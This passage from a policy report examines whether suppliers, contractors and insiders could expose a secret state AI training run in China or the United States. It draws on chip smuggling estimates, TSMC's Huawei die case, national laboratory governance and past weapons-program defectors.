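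They then had to guess how much smuggling nobody had noticed. Their central assumption is that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true detection rate could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%, which is the main reason the final range is so wide. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

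The other method uses evidence about sellers inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal. Reporters have found dozens of them, some offering a few chips at a time and others thousands. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. Combining the two methods gave 660,000.

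An analyst at ChinaTalk reached a lower figure of 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates build on the same study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The chips that China acquired legally were not mostly Chinese either. They include H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips also had foreign parts. Epoch AI counts about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs made by the end of 2025, worth around 460,000 H100-equivalents. Their memory came from the stockpile or from smugglers, and TSMC had made many of their processors. So at the end of 2025, China had very few advanced AI chips whose processor and memory both came from Chinese factories.

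Huawei's 2026 production changes that somewhat. Adding its 880,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly 1.9 million China had at the end of 2025 gives about 2.8 million. If 500,000 of these need no foreign memory, they make up 18% of the total. Without the doubtful 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, the share is about 14%. If the 950PR's memory is foreign, the share is about 4%. These percentages are rough because they leave out other Chinese chip designers and anything China imported or smuggled in 2026. But at least four-fifths of the computing power in the calculation still depended on foreign companies for its processors, its memory or both.

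Smuggled Nvidia chips would be especially useful for a forbidden training run because Nvidia's software is more mature than Huawei's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

The foreign companies that made these chips cannot take them back. China could fill a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents with less than 2% of the estimated smuggled chips, without ordering anything new from a foreign memory maker or waiting for CXMT to improve its yields.

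## What an outside supplier would know and whether it would report

A foreign company can be essential to China's chip industry without being able to expose a secret AI cluster. SMIC has no proven replacement for ASML's lithography machines, but ASML does not learn which data center receives the chips made with them. By contrast, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, has twice exposed where Huawei's processors came from, even though it sells Huawei nothing it needs.

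### How TSMC came to make Huawei's processors

TSMC made the processor dies for Huawei's original Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. It stopped because of US sanctions. In 2023 and 2024 it made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining equipment. In a 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China called Sophgo a front company and said it ordered the dies as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo said it had no direct business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to clear itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

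In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's best AI chip, and found that TSMC had made a die inside it. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it told them that one type of chip it made for a customer might have reached a restricted organization or ended up in that organization's product.

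A later report by the House Select Committee on China puts the total at nearly three million dies, compared with an earlier estimate of two million. Each Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor, contains two dies, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million chips if Huawei lost none in packaging. At 0.76 of an H100 each, these chips would equal about 1.1 million H100s, enough for more than 100 clusters of 10,000 H100s.

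TSMC's ordinary checks did not catch this while filling the orders. The company says it has a limited view of who uses its customers' products, and that a chipmaker may be unable to verify the features that decide whether a chip needs an export license. TSMC had the design and knew exactly how many wafers it shipped, yet it missed a diversion far larger than a hidden cluster would require.

In April 2025, two people familiar with the US investigation said TSMC could pay $1 billion or more to settle it, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains. The committee chairman's letter values the wafers at about $500 million, so the reported figure looks more like the legal maximum than a forecast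 of the actual fine.

Notebookcheck's report that TSMC had already been fined is probably wrong. In August 2026 the chairman still called the penalty "potential", and TSMC's annual report lists only one material legal proceeding, a patent dispute.

### Did TSMC report itself?

Accounts differ on why TSMC went to the authorities. A person familiar with the matter told The Japan Times (2024) that TechInsights informed TSMC of its finding before publishing it, which prompted TSMC to notify the US Commerce Department. But Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC said it had acted promptly after receiving a suspicious order for something resembling the Huawei processor.

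The first account explains the timing better. The warning from TechInsights was new in October 2024, while TSMC had been making Sophgo's dies, which resembled Huawei's chip, since 2023. Both accounts could be partly true if the warning led TSMC to recheck its orders.

If the first account is right, TSMC self-reported only in a narrow sense. It told the government before the public knew, but it also knew that TechInsights was about to publish, so silence would have protected it only briefly. And if Sophgo deceived TSMC, TSMC was not reporting a scheme it had knowingly joined.

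TSMC probably acted partly out of fear of punishment, although it has not said so. Its annual report lists the loss of import or export permits among the possible consequences of breaking export rules. Losing them could cost it far more than a fine, since its North American sales subsidiary took in about NT$2.9 trillion (more than $90 billion) in 2025. The threat came mainly from the US government. In June 2026 Taiwan still did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

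Leniency theory predicts that a participant will report a scheme when it expects someone else to expose it first, and TSMC's behavior fits that prediction. That behavior is much weaker evidence that a supplier would report a suspicion nobody else shared. TSMC's experience might also discourage other suppliers, because the company came forward, cooperated and still faced a possible $1 billion fine. US export rules reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, but generally only if they do so before the government has learned of the matter from another source and opened an investigation.

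### Stricter checks on customers

The United States introduced its Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025 to prevent another case like Sophgo's. Under the rule, chipmakers had to presume that any chip made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process was a restricted AI chip, with some exceptions. In July 2026, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) warned in a letter that one loophole in the rule was still open.

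The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that on November 19 new US rules removed an exception that had let TSMC check the computing power of certain Chinese designs itself and make those below the limit. Now the customer generally needs a US license. TSMC has told its staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad.

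These checks should make it harder to repeat what Sophgo did. But they also push Chinese designers toward SMIC, which would find it much harder to inform on Beijing. TSMC will therefore know more about each Chinese customer but make fewer of China's AI chips.

### A teardown that needed no informant

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained an Ascend 910C and finished its first analyses. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that in October TechInsights said several samples contained TSMC dies and an older type of high-bandwidth memory, with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. TechInsights could learn this by examining the chips, without an insider.

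TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had examined in 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it. Huawei could have been using up old stock. A teardown can identify who made a part, but a few samples cannot show how many of the dies Huawei has or which intermediary supplied them.

Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reported that China blacklisted TechInsights within a week, barring it from doing business with anyone in the country. TechInsights can still examine chips that reach it through other countries. But a government building a secret cluster would have no reason to sell any of the cluster's chips. If the cluster used ordinary Ascends, a teardown of one sold elsewhere would reveal what the chips were made of, but not that the cluster existed.

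### What suppliers learn in ordinary business

Foreign suppliers easily pass the independence part of the test applied earlier to Chinese companies. Beijing does not own them or appoint their managers, and their own governments could protect them if they refused an order. That gives each of them 6 points out of 8, above the cutoff of 5, before counting what they would lose if the breach were discovered. Whether they could inform on China depends mostly on what they know.

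Toolmakers have the best view of a factory. According to a congressional letter quoted by the House committee, US officials who want to check where a tool ended up need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort them. A toolmaker's service engineers may already be in the building. They know which machines are there, what software the machines run, what breaks and roughly how heavily the fab uses them.

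Suppliers may know about a new production line before governments do. Reuters reported that the chipmaker Huali was preparing a 7-nanometer line in Shanghai but did not name the suppliers. Any toolmaker that sold directly to Huali would know what it had delivered.

Whenever a Chinese fab has outside engineers repair a machine, a toolmaker such as ASML makes one fewer service visit and so loses some of this access.

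Other suppliers see less. A company that sells replacement laser parts can estimate how many exposures a fab has made. A photoresist maker knows how much each fab orders. A memory maker knows how many stacks it sold and who bought them first, but it may lose track once a distributor resells them. Design-software companies know who has a license and may learn from support requests which manufacturing process a customer is designing for, but they do not learn how many chips a fab later makes from the design.

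The table scores how much each supplier would know in two situations. In the first, Huawei diverts some of its ordinary chips to a hidden cluster. In the second, the government builds a secret fab. The scores use the same 0 to 2 scale as those for the Chinese companies and assume direct sales, since a supplier that sells through an intermediary would know less.

| Supplier | What it ordinarily learns | Diverted chips | Secret fab |
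|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmakers, such as TSMC | The design, the number of wafers, the first delivery address | 1 | Not involved |
| Toolmakers, such as ASML | The machines in each fab, their faults and how heavily the fab uses them | 0 | 2 |
| Makers of laser parts, such as Gigaphoton | How quickly the lasers wear out | 0 | 1 |
| Photoresist makers, such as JSR | How much each fab orders | 0 | 1 |
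| Memory makers, such as SK Hynix | The number of stacks sold and the first buyer | 1 | 1 |
| Design-software companies, such as Synopsys | Who has a license and, sometimes, for which process | 0 | 0 |

### How closely suppliers could count China's chips

Suppliers might still reveal a breach if their combined records showed that China was making more chips than it declared, but the difference for one cluster would be very small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 20,000 of them, so it would raise SMIC's orders for photoresist or laser parts by less than 2%. Ordinary changes in a fab's inventory could easily hide that increase.

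The share of dies that work is a bigger problem. With 143 dies on each wafer and 30% of them working, SMIC would need about 50,000 wafers for the 1.07 million chips. Even if the suppliers could count those wafers exactly, assuming that 30% of the dies worked when 31% did would make them underestimate Huawei's supply by about 36,000 chips, nearly twice as many as the hidden cluster needs. SMIC and Huawei know the true share, but their foreign suppliers generally do not.

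Knowing how many lithography machines SMIC has narrows the estimate even less, because it sets only a very high ceiling on output. One machine doing 100 exposures an hour all year could process about 17,500 wafers if each needed 50 exposures, and that would be enough for roughly 375,000 Ascend 950s.

Suppliers' records would be much better at revealing a large deception than a small one. If China declared 500,000 AI chips but its fabs were using enough photoresist and laser parts for a million, inspectors would have good reason to demand an explanation.

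### Why a supplier might keep quiet

A company that sold its products legally is unlikely to be punished at home, even if a customer later used them in a breach, so leniency gives it little reason to report. An AI agreement could change that by requiring suppliers to report specific warning signs, such as a machine that has moved without explanation, and by punishing those that don't.

Companies that break export rules face fines, but these can be small compared with the sales. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, or 50% of its $72 million in illicit sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). Seagate paid $300 million in 2023, or 27% of the $1.1 billion in hard drives it sent to Huawei.

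Suppose a company makes a 30% profit on illegal sales. If it expected the maximum fine, twice the value of the sales, they would stop being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 15%. At the rate Bosch paid, the chance would have to exceed 60%. At Seagate's rate, the company would come out slightly ahead even if discovery were certain. Fines as low as Bosch's and Seagate's give a company little reason to confess, though losing its export permits or American customers could hurt it much more than a fine.

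Toolmakers also have a lot of Chinese business to protect. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, the House committee found. China's share of ASML's DUV machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. A toolmaker that reported one Chinese fab could lose its sales to every fab in China.

Some suppliers also have factories in China. TSMC's Nanjing subsidiary had assets of about NT$167 billion (more than $5 billion) at the end of 2025, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory plants in the country. These companies could report safely to their own governments, but their staff and property in China would be exposed, so they score only 1 out of 2 for having someone safe to tell.

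Chinese law adds to the risk for local staff. The 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organizations to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies or citizens, and lets those harmed sue. The 2021 Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. In 2023, China broadened its espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data related to national security. A Dutch manager who reported from records kept in the Netherlands would face much less danger than a Chinese service engineer who copied a log in Shanghai.

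Rewards would work better for employees than for companies. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of a penalty, which would be $100 million to $300 million of a $1 billion penalty. That could change an employee's life, but it would not compensate a toolmaker for losing billions of dollars in Chinese sales every year. A company is more likely to report if it has little business left in China, has broken a rule itself and expects someone else to expose the breach soon.

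### What past suppliers could still reveal

Former suppliers still have their sales records. TSMC knows how many wafers it shipped for Sophgo, when, and to what address. If it kept the design files, inspectors could compare them with a die found in any data center and confirm whether the die came from those orders.

These records could also help inspectors look for a hidden reserve of chips. The roughly 610,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had made by the end of 2025 would contain 1.2 million dies. If TSMC supplied three million in all, Huawei would have to account for the other 1.8 million. Many went into 910Bs, and others failed in packaging or might still be in storage. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 26,000 dies, so inspectors could miss it even if they counted carefully.

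Memory makers could replace some of the guesses about China's stockpile, such as Huawei's share of it, with actual figures. Samsung and SK Hynix know who their first buyers were, and those buyers' records might show where the memory went next.

Lithography machines are far easier to count than chips. China imported roughly 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and the manufacturers know each machine's serial number and where they delivered it. Inspectors could ask China to show them every machine in those records. China would have to explain where any missing machine was, though its absence would not prove that a secret fab existed.

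Suppliers may not keep such records for as long as the machines last. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, so a supplier could lawfully start discarding its 2024 records in 2029 unless a government asked it to keep them.

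## Government-run laboratories in the United States

The US government owns most of the laboratories in a research network that has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and since November 2025 it has been building a national AI program around them. It does not own Nvidia, TSMC or any leading AI lab, so these laboratories are the closest thing the United States has to a state AI stack. As with China, the test assumes that the national leadership, here the president, ordered the breach.

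### Who runs Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Federal employees run one of them, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. At each of the other 16, a contractor employs the staff and runs the site, while the government owns the main facilities and pays the costs. The department sets the contractor's goals, keeps its own officials at the site and grades the contractor every year. The grade affects the contractor's fee and its chances of keeping the contract.

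Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, has the first large computer built for the new AI program. UT-Battelle manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). The company is a nonprofit partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a private research organization that helps run several other national laboratories.

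UT-Battelle gets 2 points for its owners, because neither belongs to the federal government. It gets 1 for its managers, because it picks the laboratory's director but needs the department's approval. It gets 0 for its ability to refuse an order, because the department could end the contract and bring in another company, most of the staff would probably stay, and the government would keep the computers. It gets 1 for the business Battelle might lose in a scandal. The total of 4 is too low for UT-Battelle to count as independent. Still, ending such a large contract early would make the news, so a refusal might raise questions even if UT-Battelle never explained it.

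The new computer, Lux, has more than 4,000 MI355X chips from the American designer AMD, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates it. Together, the chips can do about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second when training a model with 8-bit numbers. An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so Lux has the capacity of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which the example agreement would require the United States to declare it.

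Lux would therefore need about three days to exceed Scher and colleagues' limit. That is about 35,000 server-hours on its 500 servers, or 1% of the 3.5 million available in a year. Half of the available hours go to the government's AI program, and the rest go to paying customers and to AMD, which helped pay for the machine and uses it for development and testing. If the government took all of Lux for three days, AMD and the customers would notice that they couldn't use it. A run on half the machine would take about six days and might not affect them.

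The federal government also owns Oak Ridge's power supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The president appoints TVA's directors with the Senate's consent and can remove them, as President Trump did with three directors in 2025. TVA scores zero on all four independence questions. It would also see little change in power demand from Lux. AMD rates each MI355X chip at up to 1.4 kilowatts, so Lux's chips draw up to about 6 megawatts in total, while the laboratory's older supercomputer, Frontier, already draws more than 20.

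Lux's security rules allow export-controlled data, but a secret project would fit better at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The NNSA, the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, is getting two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos in New Mexico (NNSA, 2026). Mission is for classified work, so everyone who uses it will already have a security clearance and a legal duty to keep that work secret.

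### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission, the program behind Lux, on November 24, 2025, through the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order compares the program's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It told the energy secretary to bring the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models together on one platform, and to try to show it working on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

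Genesis had grown by late 2026. NASA, the War Department and the health department joined in July, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). That month Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, put the program at $5 billion. The program had 297 projects at the end of its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

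Private companies are involved in nearly all of it. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists 24 organizations that signed agreements with the department, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. A computing credit usually buys time on a company's own machines or on a cloud provider's, so the work may not happen in a government building.

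Genesis would be a poor place to hide a forbidden training run, because too many outsiders are watching it. In November its head, Darío Gil, had to answer reports that his office was diverting other research money to the program (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the think tank IFP urges Congress to demand clear goals.

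A classified project on the same platform would get much less attention. The White House order requires the platform to follow classification rules and the department to vet everyone who uses it. The yearly progress reports go to the president, and the order does not require anyone to send them to Congress.

### Where the laboratories' chips come from

The government controls the building and the electricity at Oak Ridge, but it does not control anyone who could make Lux's MI355X chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the MI355X combines parts made with 3-nanometer and 6-nanometer processes. TSMC makes both kinds of parts for AMD. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, so Lux needed about 32,000 stacks. AMD buys the HBM from Samsung and Micron. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the servers.

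The next machines will need the same kinds of supplier. HPE is due to deliver Oak Ridge's Discovery in 2028, and it also uses AMD chips. The two Los Alamos computers use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which also depends on TSMC and on the Korean and American memory makers. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, at a plant that American officials could enter but that still belongs to a Taiwanese company. Micron is American but has made most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

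Intel is the only American company that makes its own advanced processors, and the government is now one of its largest shareholders. In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the government about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants that Congress had already funded. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories.

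The shares therefore give the government very little formal control. Political pressure probably matters more. Two weeks before the deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Tan met Trump, kept the job and agreed to the sale. Even if Intel did whatever the government asked, it would still need ASML's lithography machines and another company's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

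In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) warn that American data centers rely on Chinese factories for key components, which Beijing could use for spying or sabotage. They add that moving this production to the United States would take years. Orders for these components could also lead China to suspect that the United States was building something it had not declared.

A government-run US project could not grow without private and foreign companies. But like China, it could break the agreement once with chips it already had, and TSMC and Samsung would know only about AMD's old orders. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for defense, so their governments might hesitate to protect a company that exposed an American secret.

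### Proposals for a government AI project

Genesis leaves the most advanced AI models to private labs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task.

Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They therefore want a new data center with strong security from the start, and a counterintelligence effort that would also disrupt rival projects abroad. They blacked out parts of their proposal, including a description of the AI's purpose.

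Harris and Harris treat staff as a major security risk. Many researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, and Harris and Harris say the Chinese government uses family and financial ties to recruit sources, including among US citizens. A project that acted on this warning would probably exclude many experienced people. It would also have fewer employees who could escape to a home in another country.

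Their evidence on dissent points the other way. They learned about weak security at the labs partly from whistleblowers, and a former researcher told them that labs try to crack down on employees suspected of talking to the government. They want checks like those on the use of nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use a superintelligent system alone. Such checks might stop a president from misusing the system, but they can work in complete secrecy, so people abroad might never learn that it exists.

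Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make a government-run AI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should run AI development. Engineers would probably see a problem first, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve their complaints as well as record them. An engineer could stay anonymous by speaking through a representative. Urgent warnings could travel through something like CRITIC, a US system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

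The paper also proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or block the training of new models. Such a board would know about a forbidden run and, unlike UT-Battelle, could block it. Its independence would depend on who could fire its members. Since 2025 Trump has fired members of several boards that Congress meant to be independent, and the Supreme Court has let several of those firings take effect.

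All these channels end inside the US government. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop technology for verifying international limits on AI, but that technology would help inspectors more than it would help an employee who wanted to contact them.

### Who could report a breach from inside

Federal law protects contractors' employees from retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress or some other officials. One kind is a violation of law related to the contract. But if an AI agreement were only a political promise by the president, breaking it might not be illegal. An employee who discovered a breach would then have to argue that the project was an abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety. Hastings-Woodhouse would relax the danger requirement to cover anyone who reasonably believed that speaking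 up would make a catastrophe less likely.

An inspector general investigates a department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Energy Department's. Eight of them sued, and a federal judge found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A president who could fire inspectors general openly might also replace one who was asking about a secret cluster.

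The system can still work under pressure. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged it credible and urgent, which gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days to send it to Congress. When the acting director withheld it, the inspector general told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed, and the committee received it about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump fired the inspector general the following April.

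But Trump's opponents controlled the House in 2019 and wanted to investigate him. Congress might support a breach of an AI agreement, especially if members thought China was cheating too. The president can also limit who knows, because the law lets the president inform only eight congressional leaders of the most sensitive covert actions.

A member of Congress who did object would have a protection that no laboratory employee has, because the Constitution bars prosecuting members for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in the public record.

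Courts can help a company refuse a government demand. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War. The modern threat is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might also use it to control the supply of computing power, though experts dispute how much authority it grants. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Defense Department demand to drop its limits on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

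That dispute was public, but refusing an order does not always expose it. In 2007 Yahoo refused to give the government certain customers' data and fought the order in a secret surveillance court. The government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008 and complied, and the public did not see most of the details until 2014. The same could happen to a lab that went to court over a classified training run.

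The press is harder for a president to control. American courts very rarely stop a newspaper from publishing a secret, though the government can prosecute the person who leaked it. Editors may also agree to delay a story. The New York Times held its story about the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping for about a year at the government's request before publishing it in December 2005. A forbidden training run could finish during a delay that long.

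### Why telling foreign inspectors could be a crime

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offense. It rises to life in prison, or death in some cases, if someone gives the information to a foreign government with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help another country.

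The location of a secret AI cluster would very likely count as national defense information. An international inspectorate might not count as a foreign government, but a Chinese official working for it could. An informant's good motives would help little in court, because judges have generally not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public.

An order that President Obama signed in 2009 prohibits officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law. An employee can use that rule to challenge the classification through official channels, but it does not permit the employee to ignore the classification and call an inspector.

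Congress could change this with a law letting employees give inspectors a few specific facts, such as a cluster's location, size and purpose. The agreement alone might not be enough, because American courts often do not enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out. Without such a law, employees can lawfully report a breach only to American institutions, and the other countries in the agreement would learn of it only if an American official, a court or a newspaper made it public.

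### The United States and China compared

The table lists scores for the organizations that would be involved in a secret project at Oak Ridge. Intel did not supply Lux, so its row describes a hypothetical case in which it made the chips for a future machine. The last column gives the total for the closest Chinese equivalent.

| Link | US project's participant | Owners | Managers | Refusing | Harm if found | Total | Knowledge | Chinese equivalent |
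|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor design | AMD | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | Huawei, 5 |
| Chipmaking | TSMC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | SMIC, 3 |
| Chipmaking | Intel | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | SMIC, 3 |
| Memory | Samsung, Micron | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | CXMT, 3 |
| Data center | UT-Battelle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | State telecom companies, 0 |
| Electricity | TVA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | State Grid, 1 |
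| AI labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | DeepSeek and Moonshot, 5 |

Huawei, DeepSeek and Moonshot fail the test despite their 5 points because they score zero on the ability to refuse. The American companies score 1 because they can go to court and have sometimes won. TSMC and Samsung score 1 instead of 2 because their governments depend on Washington.

Only AMD and the AI labs are both independent and likely to know about the breach. AMD knows a lot about Lux because it shares the machine, but it would know much less about a classified computer that it had only sold. The AI labs would know about a secret run only if the government needed their help. The government probably would need it, since the national laboratories have little experience of training frontier models. OpenAI provided the models that Los Alamos began running on its Venado supercomputer in 2025.

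A centralized project could remove even those informants. If the government used the Defense Production Act to make OpenAI or Anthropic take part, and the courts allowed it, the company's score for refusing would fall to zero. Its total would be 5, the same as DeepSeek's, and it would fail the test for the same reason.

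## Scientists and engineers who break with a state program

Even when no organization in a state project can refuse an order or safely report it, one employee may decide to talk. No insider is known to have exposed a secret state AI project, so the best evidence comes from secret weapons programs in which one government controlled the laboratories, factories and staff.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

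The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons and took effect in 1975. Soviet leaders then enlarged their weapons program instead of closing it. Ken Alibek told the US Congress in 1998, in testimony titled *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, that more than 60,000 people worked on the program by the late 1980s. About 32,000 of them belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization where Alibek was second in command. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, plus five military sites.

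The secret lasted 14 years after the treaty took effect. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek fled to the United States with his family in 1992. He recalls in *Biohazard* that he gave officials there their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work.

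Western governments already had one clue, an accident in April 1979 in which anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. After newspapers reported deaths there in early 1980, US analysts rechecked satellite images and intercepted signals and found possible support for the story, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. For ten years outsiders argued about the accident without knowing how large the program behind it was.

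Pasechnik's defection did not end the program. The Spectator (1993) reported that the British and American governments raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who until August 1991 said only that he would look into it. The program was still running when foreign inspectors visited in 1991, and Alibek says the Soviets covered up the evidence as best they could. President Boris Yeltsin banned the work in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik defected. A government that gained two years this way could finish many forbidden training runs.

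The military side of the program kept its secrets much better. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, says that outsiders learned what they know from people who worked for Biopreparat. The officers and officials who ran the program have discussed it publicly only to deny that it existed or was offensive. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, though military scientists sometimes let information slip in relaxed moments. A government could therefore lower its risk of a leak by staffing a hidden AI cluster with soldiers, if enough of them knew how to train a frontier model.

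### Insiders in other secret weapons programs

Vil Mirzayanov worked at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in a newspaper that the institute had created a new class of nerve agent, now known as Novichok, while Moscow was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The security service arrested Mirzayanov the next month for disclosing state secrets, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1994. The arrest made the story more believable, because accusing him of disclosing state secrets implied that what he had revealed was real.

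Iraq had to declare its weapons programs to international inspectors after losing the Gulf War in 1991. That year an Iraqi engineer defected and described plants that enriched uranium with calutrons, machines built around huge magnets. Western intelligence agencies had suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed this method, partly because they considered it obsolete.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan after a family quarrel. Inspectors already knew that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed. In July Iraq had admitted making biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. After Kamel fled, the government admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. It also handed over more than half a million pages of documents and blamed Kamel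 for hiding the papers. Iraqi officials wanted to disclose what they could before Kamel did, the same race that leniency programs create among companies. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after the government promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center, secretly took about 60 photographs there and gave them to the British newspaper The Sunday Times in 1986. American intelligence had concluded years earlier that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu's photographs showed that it probably had many more than people thought. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not expose a breach of it.

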